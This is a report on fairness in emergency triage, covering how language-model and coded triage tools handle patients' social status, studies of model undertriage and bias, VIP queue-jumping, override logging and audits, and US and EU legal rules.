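| The patient sleeps outdoors | Hours in the cold and body temperature | Whether the patient has somewhere safe to recover |
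| The patient is uninsured and delayed coming because of cost | The date the symptoms began | Whether the patient can get a follow-up appointment |
| The patient needs an interpreter | Whether the nurse took the history through one | The language for discharge instructions |
| The patient works in a paint factory | Any recent exposure to solvents | Whether the patient can rest at home |
| The patient is a hospital trustee | Nothing | Nothing |

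*An illustrative way to divide social information between the two steps.*

A language barrier can leave a patient's history incomplete and hide an emergency, though it does not make the patient sicker. If the nurse could not get an interpreter, the tool should mark the severity level as provisional and flag the patient for a second interview. Deleting the language field would leave the history incomplete and remove the warning about it.

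This division takes work because someone has to ask how long the patient was outside, and a hurried nurse may find it quicker to type "homeless". The labels will then reappear in the free text, where the model can read them.

### Coded rules and reference texts

Ordinary code assigns the same triage level whenever a nurse enters the same findings. The version of the ESI rules that Romero Milà and colleagues coded could therefore run alongside the nurse's own triage and flag cases where the two levels differ. They project that length of stay would rise by 1.0% to 4.6%, or about 3 to 13 minutes for a stay of 292 minutes, the median after TriageGO was introduced.

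This kind of projection has to make assumptions about how a department would behave. Nurses might ignore the check, or describe findings more mildly to avoid triggering it. Managers might respond to a longer queue at level 2 by opening more beds. Past records also show how long patients stayed after nurses chose their levels, and the patients the code would move to another level may differ from those patients. The actual figure could be above or below the projected range.

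Hospitals can test simple triage rules in field trials. In a 13-week trial with more than 11,000 patients at Mayo Clinic Arizona, a simple triage protocol shortened stays by 11 minutes (Shryock, 2026). The protocol concerned where patients should receive care, so its result can't be applied to a check on acuity. A hospital could run a similar trial of an ESI check and measure both the delay and any change in the gaps between social groups.

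Rules can also make a tool consistently wrong. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) compared a language model given an ordinary prompt with a version also given rules. Across 40 cases, the version with rules gave each case the same ESI level in all 20 runs, while the ordinary version gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. But on 10,030 past visits, the version with rules chose a less urgent level than the hospital's recorded level in 29.8% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the ordinary version.

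The most dangerous errors were among patients whom the hospital had recorded at level 1. The version with rules put 45.1% of them at level 3 or a less urgent level, compared with 1.9% for the ordinary version. The fault may lie in these particular rules rather than in coded rules generally. Heerschap and colleagues did not vary the patients' wealth or rank, but a tool that so badly underrates the urgency of nearly half of the sickest patients would be unsafe even if it treated rich and poor alike.

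Writing a rule into a prompt is less reliable than running it as code, because a language model may read the rule and fail to apply it. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models increasingly long portions of a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The triage levels the models assigned depended mostly on the first four turns, which contained the main complaint. Deleting turns from the first half of the remaining conversation made almost no difference.

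Asking the models for explicit plans, turning on their built-in reasoning and taking a vote among five answers all failed to solve the problem, and four of the six models did worse with each of these methods. On 50 conversations where models and clinicians could decide when they had heard enough, the best model's weighted kappa was 0.295, while each of three clinicians scored at least 0.887. Another language model wrote these conversations, but the tested models also made little use of later turns in 50 conversations that clinicians wrote.

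For the adult with moderate abdominal pain, this suggests that a model could settle on a level before it reaches the heart rate of 104, whereas code will always compare 104 with the limit of 100.

Developers have also tried looking up relevant passages in a triage handbook and adding them to the prompt. In the training study by Aljohani and colleagues, this reduced GPT-4o's disagreement with nurses from 57.0% to 48.2%, although undertriage rose from 7.4% to 10.3%. The specially trained Qwen model did much worse with the passages. Its disagreement rose from 25.9% to 66.2%, nearly all of it overtriage. The longer prompt may have caused this, because the model had been trained on short cases without handbook passages. Disagreement also rose, to between 33% and 44%, when three or four copies of the trained model voted, each with a different role.

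A Hong Kong study, Hang Sheung Wong and Tsz Kwan Wong's *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026), had better results. The researchers supplied DeepSeek-V3 with passages from the local triage guidelines and similar cases from 3,000 earlier visits. They tested it on 236 other visits, for which senior nurses had agreed on a triage level without seeing the level originally assigned. The model matched the senior nurses in 80.2% of cases with the added material and 54.2% without it. With the five levels grouped into three bands, the added material reduced overtriage from 28.8% to 12.7%, while undertriage stayed below 2%.

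These tests used past records from one hospital and measured accuracy, not the effect of status. The earlier visits could even bring status back in. If the search picks a past case partly because its note mentions the same kind of housing or job, the model will receive the scores nurses gave other people of that standing. Restricting the search to the complaint, age, medical history and vital signs would reduce this risk, and a counterfactual test could show whether any remains.

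### Separate answers for acuity and disposition

Asking the tool for acuity and disposition separately lets readers tell whether a different referral comes from a different rating of the illness or from an assumption about the patient's access to a doctor. In Wong's headache test, Gemini's severity rating hardly changed while its emergency referrals varied widely. Readers who saw only the referrals could not have told which explanation applied.

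Both tools that Heerschap and colleagues tested already give clinicians an ESI level and the patient a separate care recommendation. In the repeat runs, the ordinary version gave its most common ESI level 85% of the time and its most common recommendation 95% of the time, so the two answers can evidently vary separately.

The acuity step should run first, on clinical facts alone, and the software should save its result before the disposition step receives anything about the patient's circumstances. Asking for acuity and disposition as separate answers is not enough if the model receives the patient's insurance status before giving either. Insurance affected the ESI level Qwen2.5-7B assigned even when the model was asked for nothing else.

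The disposition step can then use the saved level and the answers to a few questions that the tool asks everyone: Can you see a doctor within two days? Will anyone be with you tonight? Could you get back here if you felt worse? Wong objected to the ZIP code effect partly because patients could not correct an assumption Gemini never mentioned. Direct questions let patients from poor and rich areas alike say whether they have a good doctor.

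Patients will sometimes be wrong about how soon they can get an appointment, so their answers shouldn't be able to cancel urgent care. If the acuity step shows that the headache needs evaluation today, a specialist appointment next week is no reason to stay away from the hospital, though one this afternoon might be if the specialist can arrange the necessary scan. This rule would correct the failure that Wong considers hardest to defend, in which Gemini sent only 58% to 72% of patients from the richer ZIP codes to the emergency room.

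The design also gives testers a clear standard. Changing a patient's insurance, address or job should not change the acuity level, and the disposition should change only when an answer about access to care changes. None of these studies tested a tool built this way, so it is still unknown whether it would reduce unequal treatment in practice.

### The patient with abdominal pain

The adult with moderate abdominal pain and a heart rate of 104 would go through a combined design as follows:

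1. The nurse enters the patient's age, sex, complaint, medicines and vital signs, when the pain began, and whether the patient could be pregnant. Insurance, address, occupation and any trustee flag stay in a part of the record that the acuity step can't read.
2. Code applies the ESI rules. The nurse answers no at decision points A and B. The blood tests and CT scan count as two resources, which gives level 3, and the heart rate triggers a second look.
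3. A language model searches the nurse's note for findings that might justify level 2, such as a rigid abdomen, and shows the exact words it found. It does not choose a level.
4. The nurse measures the heart rate again after a set time. If it is still above 100, the tool recommends level 2, in line with the handbook's advice. Otherwise it recommends level 3.
5. After a doctor has examined the patient and seen the scan, the disposition step asks whether the patient could return the next morning for another examination.

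If the nurse enters the same findings, a trustee and a cleaner get the same recommendation at step 4. But at step 5, if the scan is unclear and the cleaner cannot come back in the morning, the hospital might keep the cleaner overnight and let the trustee go home. The reason would be in the record, and it would not have affected how long either waited to be seen.

The language model at step 3 still needs a counterfactual test. It can't raise the level by itself, but if a note mentions that the patient is on the hospital board, the model could pick out a greater number of worrying findings than it would for a cleaner. A tester could run the same note with and without that detail and count the findings the model shows each time.

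Step 4 narrows the nurse's discretion, so it could move some patients up unnecessarily. Some people's hearts normally beat fast, and pain or anxiety can keep a pulse above 100 without serious illness. Moving all of them up would lengthen the queue at level 2. Before turning the rule on, a hospital could use past records to estimate how many patients the rule would move up and how many of those later needed urgent treatment.

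The software should also set the time of the second measurement and remind the nurse when it is due. Otherwise, a nurse might check a trustee in a side room after ten minutes and a cleaner in the waiting room after an hour. If both still have a fast pulse, the trustee would reach level 2 fifty minutes sooner, even though the same rule applies to both.

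## Hospital procedures and legal duties

Suppose the trustee's second heart rate is 92, so the tool recommends level 3. An administrator then phones the triage desk, and the nurse changes the level to 2. The tool ignored the trustee's status, as its developers intended, but the trustee still goes ahead of everyone at level 3. If the chart keeps only the final level, later readers can't tell that the tool recommended a different one.

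Staff can also get the trustee seen early without rejecting the tool's advice:

| What staff do | What an ordinary chart shows | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Change level 3 to level 2 | Level 2 | The tool's recommendation and the reason for the change |
| Describe the pain as worse, so that the tool itself recommends level 2 | Level 2 | Earlier versions of the entries and the time of the phone call |
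| Keep level 3 but give the trustee the next room | Level 3 | Arrival and rooming times for everyone who was waiting |
| Ask a doctor to see the trustee informally | Possibly nothing | A registration record for every patient |

*Four ways around a triage tool that ignores status.*

An override log, which records each time staff reject the tool's recommendation, would catch only the first of these. The second and fourth are real risks. In *Beware of inconsistent care when treating VIPs*, Kusterbeck quotes a lawyer who warns that prominent patients may demand a more severe code to avoid waiting. The same article describes doctors who ask colleagues for informal advice without recording it. Louise Andrew, a consultant on emergency medicine and liability, advises hospitals to register every patient, including their own staff, even under strong pressure to make an exception.

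### Recording acuity before the flag appears

A hospital can set up its software so that the triage nurse doesn't see a VIP flag, donor note or insurance field until the acuity level is saved. The software then permanently records that first level, the time it was saved and any later changes. If a trustee's level changes from 3 to the more urgent 2 a minute after the flag appears, a reviewer can ask what the nurse learned in that minute.

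Some flags have a legitimate purpose. George Washington University Hospital has a protocol for VIPs, and one of its emergency doctors told Kusterbeck that most of the differences were administrative, such as restricted access and extra security. A hospital could therefore send the flag to security or the manager who assigns private rooms, and keep it off the triage screen. A record of donations doesn't help with access or security, so emergency staff don't need to see it.

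No published study appears to have tested this order of steps in triage. It should work best when staff would otherwise learn of a patient's status only from a flag on a screen. It can't stop a nurse from recognising a senator, or an administrator from phoning ahead about a trustee.

### Reasons and requests

Nurses need to be able to reject a tool's recommendation, because triage with TriageGO still missed some critically ill patients. Overriding the tool can therefore be good care, and a hospital that treated every override as suspicious would discourage nurses from correcting it.

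Hospitals can require nurses who change a patient's triage level to log the clinical finding behind the change, such as a rigid abdomen or new confusion. An entry of "clinical judgment" is too vague to check. If another person asked for the change, the nurse should also record that person's name and what they reported. A doctor's report that the patient fainted an hour ago is a clinical reason, unlike an administrator's comment that the patient is a friend of the chairman. The log should also cover decisions to give a patient a room out of turn, since these can favour a patient without changing the triage level.

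The Yale researchers who studied queue jumping similarly suggest digital tools that make clinicians explain why a patient went ahead of others, according to Healthcare Dive. Nobody seems to have tested whether such tools reduce unexplained jumps.

Requiring a nurse to select a reason may not be a reliable safeguard. Some organ procurement workers entered false reasons for skipping patients, and a nurse under pressure could just as easily choose "looks unwell" from a menu. Recording the requester's name may be the stronger safeguard, since an administrator who expects a reviewer to see the request has a reason not to make it, but it works only if the nurse dares to enter the name.

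### Audits of scores and queues

The evidence is better for audit and feedback, in which reviewers compare past triage decisions with a standard and show staff the results. In *Evaluation and Enhancement of Triaging Services Through Quality Improvement Tools*, Majeed, Alkubaisi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 554 triage records from primary care in Qatar, changed the practices that had caused problems, and reviewed 470 records a year later. Nurses' correct use of the medical emergency category rose from 63% to 90%, and overtriage fell from 37% to 10%. *Improving the Accuracy of ED Triage Using the Australasian Triage Scale* reports that correct scores rose from 73.8% to 90.6% after staff training and other changes.

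These are large improvements, but both projects compared results before and after a package of changes, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the audit itself or would have happened anyway. In Qatar, the share of emergencies that a doctor attended within the five-minute target rose only from 48% to 55%, despite the better scores. The gains are also averages, so the gap between rich and poor patients may stay the same if nurses make fewer mistakes with everyone.

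A review of unequal treatment has to compare groups, and a busy department has enough patients to compare them by insurance type. If staff passed over 27% of privately insured patients and 30% of Medicaid patients, a relative gap like the one at Yale, a reviewer would need about 3,500 visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Many departments see that many patients within a few months, although a fair comparison must also allow for crowding and time of arrival.

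The same method works badly for trustees and donors because there are so few of them. If about 23% of all patients go ahead of someone who was due first, a department with 100 flagged visits a year could reliably detect favouritism only if the share among flagged patients reached about 35%. It makes more sense to examine each flagged visit individually, which is easy with only 100 a year.

Reviewers should also work out the correct order twice, once from the final levels and once from the levels nurses saved before any flag appeared. Say Ana arrives at 10:00 and the trustee at 10:40, both at level 3, and the nurse then moves the trustee up to level 2. If the trustee is seen before Ana, that order is correct by the final levels but not by the original ones, and the reviewer can check whether a new symptom explains the change.

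No trial appears to have tested whether showing staff how often they let patients from each group jump the queue makes the queue fairer. The nearest evidence is that out-of-sequence organ placements have fallen since 2025, but several things changed at once, so the public dashboard may not be the cause.

### A way for junior staff to refuse

A triage nurse may find it hard to refuse a request from the head of surgery, even with a written policy. A hospital can make this easier by barring administrators from contacting triage staff about particular patients. Anyone who wants priority for a patient would have to call the doctor in charge, who has enough authority to refuse. A nurse who got such a call would only have to log and transfer it. If the doctor in charge reports to the administrator who is asking, the hospital also needs someone outside that chain of command, such as an on-call ethics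 officer, to handle the request.

Staff can also point out that special treatment may harm the VIP. Kusterbeck describes a department chairman who refused a lumbar puncture, a test of the fluid around the spinal cord, and received a late diagnosis of meningitis. Kusterbeck's article also includes a warning that a doctor too embarrassed to do a rectal examination on a demanding patient could miss a fatal bleed. These are anecdotes and hypothetical cases, but a nurse can cite them as a polite reason to follow the normal procedure.

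There don't seem to be any studies of whether such a rule changes triage decisions. It would not help much with deference that nobody demands. US military doctors favoured even retired officers, so some favouritism would probably survive even if no administrator ever called, and only a review of the queue could find it.

### The cost in time

Logging each override slows down nurses whose work is urgent, and how much depends on how long the form takes to fill in. In a department with 200 patients a day where nurses override 15% of recommendations, they would log 30 overrides a day. A 20-second form would take ten minutes of nursing time a day. A two-minute form would take an hour, most of it during the busiest periods.

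A more serious danger is that the form will stop nurses from making good corrections. If 20 of those 30 overrides are right and the form discourages one in ten of those 20, two patients a day will keep a wrong triage level. That could easily do more harm than an occasional favour to a trustee. The risk is greatest for upgrades, because a nurse who hesitates may leave a very sick patient in the waiting room.

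A change to a more urgent level should take effect at once, and the nurse should be able to add the reason later in the shift. For patients who need immediate rescue, the nurse shouldn't have to write an entry. A reason written an hour later is easier to invent, especially if test results have come back, but the software can reduce this problem by recording when the nurse wrote it. Requests from people who aren't treating the patient can wait for a full entry, since such requests don't show a clinical need to hurry.

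These figures are illustrative, as nobody appears to have measured how an override log affects triage times or the number of good corrections. A hospital could measure both by introducing the log in one department at a time.

### What EMTALA covers when a VIP goes first

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act (EMTALA) is the main US law on access to emergency care. Congress passed it in 1986 to stop "patient dumping", in which private hospitals transferred uninsured patients to public ones for financial reasons (law firm Goodwin, *EMTALA, Abortion Restrictions, and Potential Increased Enforcement*, 2026).

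The act applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare and have an emergency department. According to Georgetown CCF (2026), a health policy centre, these hospitals must give a medical screening examination to anyone who comes to the department, regardless of ability to pay. If the examination finds an emergency medical condition, the hospital must stabilise the patient or arrange an appropriate transfer. Such a condition has acute symptoms and, without immediate attention, could reasonably be expected to endanger the patient's health or seriously impair bodily functions or organs.

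The official text, govinfo's *Examination and treatment for emergency medical conditions and women in labor*, also forbids hospitals from delaying examination or treatment to ask about payment or insurance. Federal regulations still let a clerk ask about insurance during registration if this doesn't delay either one, so the patient's insurance status may be in the record before a nurse or a triage tool assigns a triage level.

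EMTALA does not set a maximum wait or the order in which patients must be seen. Triage does not normally count as the screening examination, because it only determines when the patient will get one. If a trustee goes ahead of Ana and a doctor examines Ana properly an hour later, the hospital has probably not violated the act, even though it treated her unfairly.

The hospital would face more legal risk if Ana waited so long that she effectively got no screening, or if a doctor abandoned her stabilising treatment to see the trustee. Unequal examinations could also be a violation. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, hospitals must use the same screening procedures for patients with comparable symptoms, regardless of insurance or ability to pay. A hospital that usually does a heart tracing for chest pain but skips it for uninsured patients would fail that standard. Giving a trustee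 an unnecessary extra scan is harder to call a violation, provided everyone else gets the usual examination.

Smith (2018) writes in *VIPs in the ED* that EMTALA requires hospitals to give everyone the same level of emergency treatment, regardless of VIP status. That is a sound ethical rule, but it goes further than the act, which mainly requires hospitals to examine and stabilise patients.

The act forbids hospitals from punishing an employee for reporting a violation. This rule may not protect a nurse who refuses to move a trustee ahead of other patients, or who complains about it, if the favour is legal. A hospital that wants nurses to refuse such requests should promise them protection in its own policy.

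Enforcement is another weakness. Goodwin puts the maximum penalty at $136,886 for each violation, but investigations have historically begun with complaints. Patients whom staff passed over rarely know who went first or why, so they are unlikely to complain.

In July 2026 CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, proposed that the organisations that inspect and accredit hospitals should also check some EMTALA requirements. The proposal was part of a yearly payment rule, *Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment*. *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027* (Halleman, 2026) reports that CMS finalised the rule in November, but it is unclear whether the final version kept the EMTALA proposal. The proposed checks concerned administrative duties such as signs and record keeping, so they would be unlikely to uncover favours to donors.

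### Traits that Section 1557 protects

A second US rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its regulations, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, bar hospitals from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". These include any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that even a triage flowchart counts, so the rule covers a printed copy of the ESI as well as a language model.

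Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. TriageGO leaves out race but uses age and sex, so a hospital that uses it would have to consider both. The US health department (HHS) wrote in a letter that it does not prescribe how to look for such risks. A counterfactual test would be one sensible way.

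The duty to identify tools is hard to apply to language models because a model that reads free text has no separate input for race. A note may still mention race or include a ZIP code from which the model could infer it. A hospital might wrongly conclude that it has nothing to look for, but the general ban on discrimination still applies.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the regulations that concerned gender identity. The government confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the rest remain in force, including the section on decision support tools.

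The six traits do not include wealth, fame, occupation, ties to the hospital or having Medicaid. The regulations define national origin to include linguistic characteristics, so they offer some protection to Spanish speakers. They also forbid discrimination against a patient because someone associated with the patient has one of the six traits, such as a spouse's race. This provision does not stop a hospital from treating a patient better because the patient's spouse sits on its board.

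| What happens | EMTALA | Section 1557 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk delays screening to ask about insurance | Prohibited | Not covered by itself |
| A tool rates patients as less urgent because they are Black | Covered only if it affects screening or stabilising care | Prohibited |
| A tool rates patients as less urgent because they are poor | Covered only if it affects screening or stabilising care | Not covered by itself |
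| A trustee goes ahead of an equally urgent patient | Probably not covered if everyone still gets proper care | Not covered by itself |

*How the two US laws would probably apply.*

The words "by itself" in the last column matter because wealth and race overlap. If a hospital used donor status as a pretext for favouring White patients, Section 1557 would apply. But somebody would have to show that connection, and a patient who lost a place to a White trustee would have little evidence of it without a record of who asked for the favour.

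### Software rules in the United States and Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but some triage software falls outside that category. Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria, discussed in the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let the professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

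Emergency triage is a difficult case because nurses have little time to review anything. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. According to the National Law Review, the January 2026 version removes most of that language but leaves some in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. Vendors of triage software therefore can't be sure they qualify. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so tools for patients don't qualify. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to patient software that counts as a device.

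None of the four criteria addresses whether software treats rich and poor patients alike. The fourth depends on the clinician's freedom to disagree with the tool, and that freedom also lets a nurse give a trustee higher priority.

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their training data for bias, build in automatic logging and let the people overseeing them override the output. Hospitals must keep the logs for at least six months. But these logs record how the system operated, so a hospital could probably comply without recording why a nurse rejected a recommendation or who asked for the change.

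The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which can include medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The amendment, which took effect in July 2026, also widened the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect bias. This could help a hospital that needs data on patients' ethnicity to check its triage tool.

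European law may also leave a smaller gap in protection against discrimination by wealth. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on grounds that include social origin and property, and the AI Act requires many hospitals to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. A hospital assessing a triage tool could therefore reasonably check whether it ranks poorer patients differently. The Charter would be harder to use against a favour that a trustee requests by phone, because the tool plays no part in it.
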